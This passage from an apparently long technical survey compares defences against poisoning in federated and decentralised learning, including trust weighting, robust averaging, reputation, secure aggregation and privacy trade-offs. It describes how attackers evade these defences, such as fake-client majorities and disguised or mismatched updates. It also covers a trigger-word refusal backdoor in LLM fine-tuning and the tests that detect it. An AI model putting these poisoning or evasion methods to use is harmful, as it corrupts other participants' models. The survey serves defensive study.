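4. It computes a pseudo-label for each reference example, ψ_i(x) = Σ_j w_ij f_j(x), which stands in for the missing correct label.
5. It trains its model to minimise the loss on its own labelled data plus λ times the loss on the pseudo-labelled reference data. The experiments used λ = 0.5.

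The factor β_i(x) in step 2 is one divided by the entropy of client i's prediction. Entropy is low when the model puts most of the probability on one class, so examples count for more when client i is confident about them.

Wagner and colleagues use prediction agreement to weight parameter updates. An earlier method applies trust weights to the predictions themselves, and its clients never exchange parameters.

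### Three clients, one of them wrong

In this invented example there are two classes and two reference examples, X and Y. Client 3 has trained on wrong labels.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class for X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the correct class for Y | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cosine with client 1's prediction for X | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
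| Cosine with client 1's prediction for Y | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Client 1's trust weights, ignoring confidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Client 1's trust weights, full formula | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Client 1 is more confident about X, where its entropy is 0.33, than about Y, where it is 0.67. X therefore counts about twice as much, which lowers client 3's weight from 0.21 to 0.18. Client 1's pseudo-labels give the correct class a probability of 0.72 for X and 0.63 for Y. With equal trust, these probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.57.

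Client 3 keeps a fair amount of weight because cosine similarity can stay high when clients disagree with low confidence. On Y, clients 1 and 3 favour opposite classes, but their predictions still have a cosine of 0.84 because neither is very sure. Client 3 also gives itself a weight of 0.53. If all three clients kept their first weights and averaged until they agreed, client 3's share of the consensus would be 0.28, not far below the 0.33 it would have under equal trust.

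The confidence factor has no upper limit. An example predicted with probability 0.999 counts 41 times as much as one predicted with probability 0.9, so a few very confident predictions can determine the trust weights. The argument for the factor assumes that a client can judge others better where it is confident. This is reasonable for a client with good data, but a client with wrong labels may be most confident about its mistakes.

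### Two clients with flipped labels

Fan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten clients that held the classes in unequal proportions. They also used images of skin lesions from six hospitals. Clients trained alone for five rounds before they began to collaborate. In a second version of the test, two clients had all their training labels flipped. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the clients with correct labels:

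| Method | CIFAR-10, all good | CIFAR-10, flipped | CIFAR-100, all good | CIFAR-100, flipped | Skin lesions, all good | Skin lesions, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 47.5 | 47.0 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 24.8 | 21.7 |
| FedAvg | 54.2 | 54.1 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 27.9 | 22.9 |
| FedDyn | 57.8 | 57.5 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Equal trust | 61.8 | 59.6 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 29.0 | 24.7 |
| Trust computed once | 60.4 | 60.5 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 30.2 | 24.9 |
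| Trust updated each round | 61.2 | 60.8 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 29.1 | 26.9 |

FedDyn is a variant of federated averaging that corrects for differences between clients' data. The skin lesion figures are balanced accuracies, which weight each type of lesion equally.

With flipped labels on CIFAR-10, clients that updated their trust weights every round reached 60.8% accuracy, nearly 14 points more than clients that trained alone. Clients that trusted all others equally reached 59.6%, so nearly all of the benefit came from sharing predictions and only 1.2 points from choosing whom to trust. Updating trust gained 2.1 points over equal trust on CIFAR-100, where FedDyn did marginally better, and 2.2 points on skin lesions.

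When all clients had good data, equal trust gave slightly higher accuracy than updated trust weights on CIFAR-10 (61.8% compared with 61.2%) and on CIFAR-100. The trust weights helped when labels were flipped, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 points for clients with equal trust but by only 0.4 points for clients with updated trust weights. These results are averages over three runs, reported without standard deviations, so some of the differences may be noise.

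The clients were tested on the reference images they had labelled together, so accuracy on new images could be lower, even though the clients never saw the correct labels. The paper also identifies the flipped clients as numbers 2 and 9, but the skin-lesion data has only six clients, so it is unclear how many had bad data in that test.

In another experiment, half the clients used a simple linear model and the others a deep network. The clients with linear models gave more trust to those with deep networks than they received in return. Trust weighting beat both equal trust and training alone on all three datasets, although the clients did not always reach a consensus.

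### The conditions behind the guarantees

Fan and colleagues prove that all clients will eventually make the same predictions on the reference data under three conditions. All trust weights must be positive, with each client's weights summing to one. Every model must be flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly. The same input must have the same correct answer for every client, or the same probabilities if the answer is uncertain. Each round then averages the clients' predictions as in DeGroot's model, so their differences shrink to zero. The theorem does not guarantee that the shared predictions are right.

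A second result concerns a single low-quality client. It will have the least influence on the consensus if two more conditions hold in every round until the clients agree:

- Every other client gives it a lower trust weight than it gives anyone else.
- The total trust it receives, including from itself, is the lowest in the group.

Both hold in the example above, where client 3 receives a total of 0.91 and the other two receive 1.05 each, but the result does not show that the trust formula will always produce such weights. It also does not strictly cover the flipped-label experiment, because a client with flipped labels has different answers for the same inputs. It applies more naturally to a client that has correct labels but too few of them.

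When there are several low-quality clients, the proof needs further conditions. One is that every client, including the low-quality ones, trusts each good client at least as much as it trusts any low-quality client other than itself. Two clients that have flipped their labels in the same way will probably violate this condition, because they agree with each other more than with anyone else. The guarantee may therefore not hold when low-quality clients share the same errors.

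Once all clients make the same predictions, every cosine is 1 and the trust weights become equal. Fan and colleagues see this as a safeguard because no client can keep gaining influence. However, equal weights no longer identify the clients with bad data. This does little harm while clients share only predictions, because identical predictions have identical effects. It would matter if clients used these trust weights to average parameter updates, since models that agree on the reference data can differ elsewhere. In a small curve-fitting example from the paper, three clients agreed on reference points between −4 and 4 after 20 rounds, but their models had different parameters and made different predictions outside that range.

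### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a copy of client 3 replaces client 2 in the three-client example. Client 1 now gives itself a weight of 0.54 and the two wrong clients a combined 0.46. Its pseudo-label for X still favours the correct class, with a probability of 0.53, but its pseudo-label for Y gives the correct class only 0.46. If another copy of client 3 joins, the pseudo-label for X also becomes wrong.

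An attacker can use fake clients to create a majority that agrees on wrong predictions. Such a majority can also arise by accident, for example if several hospitals use the same faulty software to label their images. In both cases, scoring clients by prediction agreement increases trust in the wrong ones.

Fan and colleagues assume that clients report their predictions honestly, but argue that a client's own labelled data gives it some protection if others don't. A harmful consensus would contradict these labels and raise the client's training loss, so honest clients might never adopt it. This protection should work for inputs similar to the client's own data. But in the curve-fitting example, clients followed the pseudo-labels where they had little data of their own. A client most needs help on those inputs, and it has no good way to tell a useful partner from a harmful one there.

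A free rider can also get a high trust weight without any data, by sending back the group's average predictions from the previous round.

### Predictions that do not come from the update

In the protocol of Wagner and colleagues, a client's outputs determine its trust weight, but the receiver adds the client's update. The protocol does not ensure that the outputs and the update come from the same model. An attacker could train an honest adapter and report its outputs, but send a poisoned update from another adapter. The outputs would look equally good in every round, so the attacker's trust weight would never fall.

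The receiver can prevent this by computing the outputs itself. It needs the sender's adapter as well as the update, because the adapter also contains what the sender has taken from other clients. The receiver should apply the new update to the adapter before evaluating it, because the original formula uses outputs from before local training.

The check removes most of the practical advantages of prediction agreement, because each client would have to receive and run every partner's adapter, as with the validation signal. Clients could reduce this work by checking only a few random partners each round, but an attacker could then do damage until a client checked it.

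FedRAD, a 2021 method, also uses both parameters and predictions. Its server averages the clients' parameters, giving more weight to clients whose predictions match the majority's. In *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024) point out that attackers can interfere with such methods through both the parameters and the predictions. They studied a simpler system in which clients send only predictions, so attackers can interfere only by sending false ones.

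### Robust averages of predictions

Distillation trains one model on the predictions of others. When clients contribute only through distillation, the server can limit an attacker's influence, which FedAvg does not do, by requiring every prediction to be a valid set of probabilities. One client among ten equally weighted ones can then change the average probability of a class by at most 0.1.

Attackers can still change the predicted class if there are enough of them. Suppose the honest clients, on average, give an example's three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If 30% of all clients are attackers and put all their probability on the third class, the overall average becomes 0.49, 0.14 and 0.37, and the first class is still the most probable. If 45% are attackers, the average becomes 0.39, 0.11 and 0.51, and the third class is the most probable.

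*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) added a robust averaging rule. For each reference example, the server finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most and removes the predictions farthest from the average in that direction. It does this twice, then averages the remaining predictions. Clients then train on their private data and on the reference data labelled with these averages.

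The researchers attacked each aggregation rule with the largest number of attackers it was designed to tolerate. On CIFAR-10, with 16 honest clients, this meant one attacker for FedAvg, four for Bulyan (a combination of Krum and a trimmed mean) and 15 for Cronus. The table shows accuracy in percent under the most damaging attack they tried. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Purchase contains shopping records.

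| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 66.8 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| FedAvg, no attack | 88.4 | 95.9 | 93.3 |
| FedAvg, under attack | 11.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Bulyan, no attack | 89.0 | 94.5 | 92.8 |
| Bulyan, under attack | 75.6 | 15.5 | 81.8 |
| Cronus, no attack | 80.1 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Cronus, under attack | 78.0 | 89.8 | 88.0 |

Attacks lowered Cronus's accuracy by at most 2.1 points on these datasets, and its clients still did better than they would have done alone. But without attackers, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.3 points below that of FedAvg. For clients that know and trust one another, this would be a large loss of accuracy in exchange for protection they may not need.

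Cronus also worked well when some clients had weak models. When four clients with a very simple model joined twelve with better ones on the Purchase data, the better models' accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points. The simple models reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% when their clients collaborated only with one another.

### Attacks designed for predictions

The Cronus study included no attacks designed specifically for averaged predictions, but Roux and colleagues developed two. In one, the attackers put all their probability on the class that honest clients consider least likely. In the other, they choose the class least similar to the one honest clients predict, such as "dog" for a picture of a ship.

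They also proposed a defence, ExpGuard, which adds up how unusual a client's predictions are over the whole reference set, whereas Cronus judges each reference example separately. ExpGuard then multiplies the client's weight by exp(−σ), where σ is this total. The weight carries over from round to round, so a client whose predictions are often unusual soon loses nearly all its influence.

The next table gives accuracies in percent on CINIC-10, an image dataset that has the same ten categories as CIFAR-10 but is larger. Nine of the 20 clients were attackers. Without attackers, accuracy was 80.2%.

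| Attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random class | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Least likely class | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| Least similar class | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |

The geometric median is the prediction with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions. A test with random labels is weak evidence of security, since even plain averaging lost only about three points in the first row. Plain averaging lost 26 and 34 points under the targeted attacks, while ExpGuard lost no more than three.

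Roux and colleagues then disguised their attacks. For each reference example, the attackers copied whichever honest client's prediction would do the most damage. This lowered ExpGuard's accuracy to about 73% on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy without attackers was 66.8%, the disguised attacks reduced it to 49.3% and 46.4%, compared with 57.2% and 62.1% for the undisguised versions. Plain averaging did slightly better than ExpGuard against the disguised attacks, but far worse against the others.

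The disguised attack requires attackers to see the honest predictions before sending their own, which they could do in any network where clients broadcast predictions one after another. Clients could prevent this by exchanging cryptographic commitments to their predictions before revealing any of them, although attackers could still guess likely predictions from earlier rounds.

All honest clients in these experiments had data from the same distribution, which makes detection easier. ExpGuard could be especially hard on an honest client with unusual data because its penalties accumulate. If the client's score is 0.5 higher than everyone else's in each round, it has less than 1% of the weight of the others after ten rounds.

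### The choice of reference data

Prediction agreement can detect only differences between models that show up on the shared data. On data without a backdoor's trigger, a backdoored model can give the same answers as a clean one and so get the same trust weight, just as it can pass validation on clean data. If clients then use these weights to average parameters, the backdoor enters the receiver's model. It should be harder to pass on if clients learn only from each other's predictions on clean data, because those predictions don't show the planted behaviour. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Roux and colleagues tested this.

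Clients can look for other kinds of damage by adding suitable inputs to the reference data. For example, they could add harmful requests and compare the models' responses to detect lost safety training. They would not need to write correct refusals, as long as most clients' models still refuse. An attacker who can contribute to the reference data could add examples containing a backdoor's trigger, but other clients could then see that the attacker's predictions on those examples differ from everyone else's.

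The reference data must also resemble the clients' data. Fan and colleagues took theirs from the same sources as the clients' training data, including 50 images from each hospital in the skin-lesion test. Finding suitable data elsewhere can be difficult. Roux and colleagues tried two public image collections as reference data for CIFAR-100, but neither gave good results, probably because the images were too different. They then used the clients' own training images, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. *Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) warns of the same problem for language models and suggests adjusting the public dataset during training to match the clients' data more closely.

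A modest amount of reference data may be enough. In one test of Cronus, using a random 2,000 of the 10,000 public examples in each round only lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 88.4%.

### From image classes to words

Several recent designs share predictions or related outputs between language models. In *Communication-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning over Wireless Networks* (2025), a server with a large model and clients with smaller ones learn from one another's outputs on unlabelled public data. *Adaptive Federated Distillation for Multi-Domain Non-IID Textual Data* (2025) has the server combine the clients' predictions on public text and return the result to them for further training. *FLoKD* (2026) requires all parties to use the same base model and exchanges the activations of their LoRA adapters on public data instead of the adapters.

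The main practical difference from image classification is that language models have many more possible outputs. At four bytes per number, predictions for 3,000 images with ten classes take up 0.12 MB, while predictions for 3,000 positions in a text take up 603 MB with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Clients therefore have to send only the largest values, as Wagner and colleagues did, or use less text.

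The large vocabulary also weakens the theoretical case for robust averaging of predictions. According to Chang and colleagues, the number of clients needed for a reliable robust average grows as d log d, where d is the length of the vectors clients send. For CIFAR-10, sending ten class probabilities instead of a whole network cuts this number by a factor of about a million. But a rank-4 adapter for GPT-2 has only about 590,000 parameters, so replacing it with predictions over 50,257 tokens cuts the number by a factor of about 14. Robust averaging may still work well in practice, but the results for image classifiers are weak evidence that it will.

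On text, the trust formula of Fan and colleagues could also struggle to separate good partners from bad ones, because nearly all models agree on the many tokens that are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word. Suppose 90% of tokens are easy and have a cosine of 1, while on the other 10% a good partner has a cosine of 0.5 and a bad one 0.2. The averages are then 0.95 and 0.92, which give almost equal trust weights. Confidence weighting makes this worse, because easy tokens have low entropy and so count for more. If their entropy is 0.1 and that of the other tokens is 3, the two partners' scores differ by only about 0.1%. A client could avoid this by comparing predictions only where models tend to disagree, but it would then have to distinguish useful disagreement from noise.

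The loss used to train a model on the combined predictions also matters. Ordinary distillation trains the model to reproduce the target probabilities, so a pseudo-label of 0.54 and 0.46 teaches it to predict a nearly even split. *EFFEKT* (2026), in which a server's foundation model learns from client predictions, swaps the prediction and target in the usual loss to give −Σ_y P(y) log T(y), where P is the server model's prediction and T is the target. For a single example, this loss is lowest when P puts all its probability on the target's most likely class. The paper presents the reversed loss as useful when supervision is unreliable, and it may well help when the majority is right but unsure. But if attackers have pushed a wrong class just past 50%, it would train the model to predict that class with near certainty.

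Exchanging predictions also does not guarantee privacy. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) examines what a client's outputs on public data can reveal about its private data.

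## Combining signals under privacy and identity limits

Weight similarity takes little computation to check but misses harmful updates that resemble honest ones. Measuring loss on held-out data catches many of these but takes much more computation. Prediction agreement is also high when models make the same mistakes. Designers therefore combine tests. Some run the slower test only on contributions that have passed a faster one, and others run several tests side by side.

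### A shortlist by distance, then a test by loss

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, designed a two-stage rule called UBAR for networks without a server. In each round, client i goes through four steps:

1. It measures the Euclidean distance between its own parameters and each neighbour's, and shortlists the closest neighbours. The length of the shortlist is ρ_i times the number of neighbours, where ρ_i is the share that the client assumes to be honest.
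2. It computes each shortlisted model's loss on a random batch of its own training data, and keeps the models whose loss is no higher than its own model's.
3. It averages the models it has kept. If none qualifies, it takes the shortlisted model with the lowest loss.
4. It mixes the result with its own parameters, in equal parts in the experiments, and takes its usual gradient step.

In this invented example, the client's own loss is 1.00 and ρ_i is 0.6, so it shortlists three of its five neighbours.

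| Neighbour | Distance | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 1.0 | 0.95 | Kept |
| B, honest | 1.2 | 0.98 | Kept |
| C, attacker making a small change | 0.8 | 1.40 | Shortlisted, fails the loss test |
| D, honest, unusual data | 3.0 | 0.90 | Not shortlisted |
| E, attacker sending random numbers | 20.0 | 6.00 | Not shortlisted |

The distance test alone would have admitted C. The loss test alone would have rejected both attackers and kept D, whose model is the best of the five. Shortlisting by distance first reduces the evaluations from five to three but excludes D. It adds protection only against a harmful model that does well on the client's batch, such as one with a backdoor, and only if that model is far from the client's.

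Guo and colleagues also show that one attacker can affect clients beyond its own neighbours when clients simply average. Each client divides what it receives by its number of neighbours plus one, so the attacker multiplies its intended change by that number in advance, once for each link. If every client has four neighbours, the attacker must add 5 × 5 = 25 to a parameter in its message to add 1 to that parameter for a client two links away.

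Researchers tested UBAR on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 30 honest clients. Attackers made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network, and the researchers measured the lowest accuracy among the honest clients. UBAR under attack did as well as averaging with no attackers. When half the network consisted of attackers that could see and imitate other clients' models, versions of Krum, the median, Bulyan and the trimmed mean all failed. UBAR took 0.55 seconds per round to combine the models, compared with 4.36 for Krum and 16.22 for Bulyan, because each client compares its neighbours' models only with its own, not with one another.

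All clients in the study had data from the same distribution, which suits a distance test. The study also did not test either stage alone. UBAR's fallback is another risk, because a client whose shortlist contains only bad models still takes half of its new parameters from one of them.

### Similarity, loss and a size limit

Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), in *Sentinel*, added a limit on size and a memory of earlier rounds. A client first drops every neighbour whose layers have too low an average cosine with its own. It then averages each remaining neighbour's validation loss over all rounds so far and computes the weight

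w_ij = exp(−max(l_j − l_i, 0) / l_i),

where l_j is neighbour j's average loss and l_i is the client's own. Weights below a threshold become zero. Finally, the client shrinks any layer that is larger than its own, much as FLTrust rescales updates. The published pseudocode has this ratio upside down, and code that followed it literally would let an oversized layer through unchanged.

In a master's thesis on Sentinel, Baltensperger set both thresholds to 0.5. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to a loss 1.69 times the client's own. For an image classifier with a loss of 0.1, this allows losses up to 0.17. For a language model with a loss of 3.6, it allows losses up to 6.1, a perplexity of about 440 compared with the client's 37. A client fine-tuning a language model would need a much stricter threshold.

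The tests used ten fully connected clients, of which 10%, 50% or 80% were attackers. When all clients had similar data and the attackers corrupted their parameters with noise, Sentinel's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed within 0.04 of FedAvg's attack-free score. Sentinel did much less well on unequal data. These are the F1 scores without any attack:

| Rule | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, unequal data | Tweets, similar data | Tweets, unequal data |
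|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.764 | 0.599 | 0.784 | 0.660 |
| Krum | 0.671 | 0.375 | 0.744 | 0.547 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.762 | 0.636 | 0.789 | 0.668 |
| Sentinel | 0.754 | 0.448 | 0.763 | 0.666 |

On CIFAR-10 with unequal data, Sentinel scored 0.15 below FedAvg in a network with no attackers. Feng and colleagues explain that an honest client with unusual data tends to fail both tests. The second test also cannot restore a client that the first has already excluded. When the task was classifying tweets as positive or negative, Sentinel scored no lower than FedAvg.

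Baltensperger also let clients share their verdicts on one another. Under the noise attack, this worked about as well as Sentinel alone.

*Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) describes a rule that accepts a model only if it passes two of three filters. The filters check the model's distance from the median of the neighbours' models, its cosine similarity to that median, and any sudden change from earlier rounds. The sudden-change filter alone would accept an attacker's harmful model if it stayed much the same every round. The distance and cosine filters compare the model with the same median, so an attack that gets past one may well get past the other.

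### Two behavioural tests for language models

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for combining tests on language models. It studies a backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests containing a trigger word. In a network of 16 clients with one attacker, honest clients absorbed the backdoor by averaging adapters and then passed it on. Attack success stayed near normal for the first 12 rounds, then climbed to 78% at the worst-affected client, so a client that waited for signs of the backdoor in its own model would react too late.

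Their defence, CHORUS, does not require clients to know the trigger. Every client that receives an adapter runs two tests on it:

- **Probe.** The prompt includes an example in which a request with an odd word gets a refusal, followed by a new request with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than a clean one. The receivers exchange the refusal rates they measured and reject the adapter if most of the rates exceed 25%.
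- **Movability.** The receiver collects refusals that the adapter produces without having seen an example of one. It then measures how much an example raises the probability of each refusal. If the adapter has memorised the sentence, its probability is already high and the example adds little. An increase of 0.5 in log-probability per token would be suspicious if the receiver's own adapter showed an increase of 3.

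A receiver rejects any adapter that fails either test. In the main setting, the probe alone missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the movability test alone missed 8%, but together they missed none. Attack success among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2% across two models (Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B) and two instruction datasets. CHORUS wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. AlignIns, a defence that compares the signs and directions of updates, wrongly rejected over a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

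Both tests look for refusals, so detecting a backdoor that plants a false answer would need different tests. The vote also requires an honest majority among each client's neighbours. The messages between receivers are small, but every receiver has to generate text with every neighbour's adapter, which at least prevents a sender from supplying false outputs.

Ablations of other combinations give mixed results. *SENTINEL* (2026), unrelated to Feng and colleagues' system, checks the signals that machines exchange when each holds a few layers of one large model. Combining four distance measures gave an F1 score of 87.8% for detecting attacks, compared with 79.0% for the best single measure. In *STAR-FL* (2026), by contrast, robust aggregation alone reduced attack success on pictures of clothing to 1.30%, lower than with the full system, which adds filters for outliers and sudden changes, though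 with some loss of accuracy on the class under attack.

Extra filters can do harm because they also remove honest updates. If two independent tests each reject 10% of honest clients, a rule that requires clients to pass both tests will reject 19% of the honest ones.

### Trust carried over from earlier rounds

A client can also combine results over time. The usual form of reputation is an exponential average,

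r_t = γ r_{t−1} + (1 − γ) s_t,

where s_t is the result of this round's test and γ sets how slowly the client forgets. With γ = 0.9, this smooths independent noise about as well as a plain average over 19 rounds, so random errors shrink to 23% of their original size.

In this example, γ is 0.8, both senders start at 0.5, and a result of 1 means the update passed. The honest client is wrongly flagged once. The attacker sends clean updates for three rounds and then poisoned ones.

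| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client's result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest client's reputation | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Attacker's result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's reputation | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Because reputation changes slowly, the false alarm does the honest client little harm, but the attacker's reputation also falls slowly. If the receiver divides the weight between these two senders in proportion to their reputations, the poisoned updates get 47% and 39% of the weight, even though both failed their tests. With γ = 0.5, the attacker's reputation would fall to 0.23 by round 5, but the false alarm would have cut the honest client's from 0.75 to 0.38.

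*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) shows this with γ = 0.9. In round 10, one client in five began reversing its gradients, and by round 30 these attackers' reputations had fallen from 1.0 to below 0.3. Some attackers then sent honest updates for a while, and their reputations partly recovered around rounds 40 to 50. By the formula, ten perfect rounds would lift a reputation from 0.3 to 0.76, although the paper describes recovery as slow and presents that as a protection.

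*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) uses running counts of passed and failed tests, and multiplies both by 0.95 every round. If reputation is the share of passes, a client with a long record without failures would have to fail 14 tests in a row before its reputation dropped below one half.

Guo and colleagues warn that an attacker can behave well until the last few rounds, when there is no time left to lower its reputation. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) adds that attackers can raise each other's reputations if clients grade one another.

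In CHORUS, a client accepts an adapter only if it passes the current tests and its sender is still in good standing, so a good record cannot excuse a failed test. This rule does not help when the tests miss the attack. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) found that attackers in the AutoDFL system had reputations of up to about 0.85 under stealthy backdoors and unequal data.

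Reputation also depends on lasting identities. If newcomers start at 1.0, an attacker can clear its record by rejoining under another name, but starting them near zero leaves honest newcomers with little influence for many rounds. In a Sybil attack, fake clients could also outvote the honest receivers in a scheme like CHORUS.

One response is to attach money to an identity, as Gauntlet does with its payments. In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model, using a blockchain protocol and economic incentives in place of the server. They report a 68% reduction in attack success for the whole framework, but did not isolate the effect of the incentives.

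### Why secure aggregation blocks selection

Secure aggregation hides each client's update behind random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose client 1 has 3, client 2 has 5, and they agree on a random mask of 40. Client 1 adds the mask and sends 43, client 2 subtracts it and sends −35, and the server gets the correct sum of 8. With adapters, clients mask every adapter parameter this way. In *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for analysing gene activity, the server sees only such totals.

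The server cannot compute any of the three signals directly from masked updates. It cannot take the cosine between two updates, load one client's model to measure its loss, or run that model on reference data to check prediction agreement. *ByzSFL* (2025) points out that encryption makes it harder even to limit the size of an update. The server can test only the combined model, as in BaFFLe.

The conflict is more direct in a network without a server, because secure aggregation would hide a neighbour's update from the same client that needs to judge it. Fake identities also weaken this protection. If one attacker controls four of the five participants and learns the sum, the attacker can subtract those four contributions and recover the fifth client's update exactly.

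### What updates, models and predictions reveal

An update can carry fairly direct traces of the training data. Suppose a LoRA layer processes a single input x, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradients for the two factors are

∇A = Bᵀg xᵀ and ∇B = g (Ax)ᵀ.

Every row of ∇A is a multiple of x, so a receiver who sees ∇A learns x up to scale, unless Bᵀg is zero. A receiver who knows A learns only Ax from ∇B, again up to scale, which at rank 4 is four numbers. Freezing a common A therefore reduces this exposure as well as removing the cross terms in averaging. Reconstruction is harder in practice because x is the layer's internal representation of a token and an update adds up many tokens and several training steps, but this does not guarantee privacy.

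| Message | What a receiver could learn | Signals it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Traces of the latest training data | Weight similarity, or the change in loss when the receiver adds the update to its own model |
| Full adapter | Text the model has memorised, and whether a given text was probably in the training data | All three |
| Predictions on reference data | The model's behaviour on those inputs, with hints about the client's topics and labels | Prediction agreement |

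A receiver that gets an adapter every round can also estimate the update by comparing the adapters from two rounds. Predictions directly expose the least information, and Fan and colleagues present control over privacy leakage as an advantage of exchanging them. The protocol of Wagner and colleagues loses that advantage because clients also send their updates. Even predictions alone can reveal something about private data. For example, a model may be unusually confident about a rare public example because its owner has similar private ones.

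### Partial remedies and their costs

One way to limit exposure is to send each neighbour only part of the model. *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (Donev, 2025) tested this in a network where each client sent a different third of its parameters to each of its three neighbours. About 19% of the clients were attackers that planted a backdoor or flipped labels. On CIFAR-10, Sentinel left accuracy intact but failed to stop the attacks. Limiting the size of updates reduced the damage but noticeably lowered accuracy. Validation is hard here because a client has to fill in the missing two thirds of a neighbour's model before running it.

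Secure computation hides updates from any single server without altering them. A client splits each parameter u into a random number s and the remainder u − s, and sends one share to each of two servers. If the servers do not collude, they can compute cosines together without either learning an update. With eight bytes per number in each share, the upload for the GPT-2 adapter grows from 2.4 MB to 9.4 MB, not counting traffic between the servers. Li and colleagues list several defences of this kind with two or three servers, and others that calculate on encrypted updates. Some of these defences compress the updates first to save computation. A private validation loss would take far more computation than a cosine, because the servers would have to run the whole language model on hidden numbers.

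Group-wise checks are simpler. The server divides the clients into groups, uses secure aggregation within each group, and tests only the group totals. With 100 clients, 10 of them attackers, and random groups of five, about 42% of groups contain an attacker. Even a perfect test would reject all of these groups, discarding 35% of the honest clients' updates. Groups of two reduce this loss to 10%, but each update is then hidden by only one other.

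Changing the groups every round helps to identify attackers. An attacker's group would fail a perfect test every time, while an honest client's group would fail in about 35% of rounds, so reputations would soon distinguish attackers from honest clients. However, the server can subtract the totals of overlapping groups. If it has the total for clients 1, 2 and 3 and later the total for clients 1, 2 and 4, and the updates have barely changed, it can work out the approximate difference between the updates of clients 3 and 4.

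Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a message by capping its size and adding random noise, which also hides similarity between clients. Protecting a client's whole update typically requires noise in every parameter about as large as the maximum length of the entire update. For an adapter with 590,000 parameters, the noise is then about 770 times as long as the update, and even two updates that were identical before the noise was added have a cosine indistinguishable from zero. With 1% of that noise, their cosine would be about 0.017, with a random error of 0.001. A ranking could still use this, but a softmax would give nearly equal weights, and so little noise would offer almost no formal privacy. Clients that only need to hide individual training examples can use much less noise.

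*FLARE* (2025), which weights clients by reputation, explicitly treats privacy and attack detection as a trade-off. Detection can still work with some privacy noise when the attack is crude. In the 2026 test with reversed gradients, honest clients' reputations stayed above 0.85 despite the noise. An attack whose updates stay within the spread of honest ones would be much harder to detect.

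## When a client does better training alone

A partner's update adds information from the partner's data, which reduces the client's random error from having few examples. It also pulls the client towards the partner's optimum, which adds a systematic error, or bias, if the two clients need different models. The best trust weight depends on which effect is larger.

### Two clients and one parameter

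Suppose two clients each estimate the best value of a single parameter for their own data. Each estimate is correct on average and has a variance of 1, the two random errors are independent, and the squared difference between the true optima is d². If client 1 gives its partner a weight of w and keeps 1 − w for itself, the bias is wd and the variance is (1 − w)² + w². The expected squared error is therefore

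E(w) = (1 − w)² + w²(1 + d²).

Its derivative, −2(1 − w) + 2w(1 + d²), is zero at w = 1/(2 + d²). At this weight the error is 1 − w, so a best weight of 0.25 means a 25% lower error than training alone.

| | d² = 0 | d² = 2 | d² = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the partner | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Error at the best weight | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Error with equal weights | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
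| Error when training alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, collaboration stops helping at d² = 2 and does serious harm at d² = 8. FedAvg gives equal weights to clients with equal amounts of data, so this result is consistent with the language experiment of Wagner and colleagues, where clients did better alone than under FedAvg.

Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in *Optimal Model Averaging* (2021), for any two distributions with finite means and variances. The best weight is never zero if the client's own estimate has any random error, but a client has to know d² to find the best weight. Any weight up to twice the best one improves on training alone, and larger weights do worse. Half the best weight achieves three quarters of the possible gain, so a client that is unsure about a partner should err on the low side.

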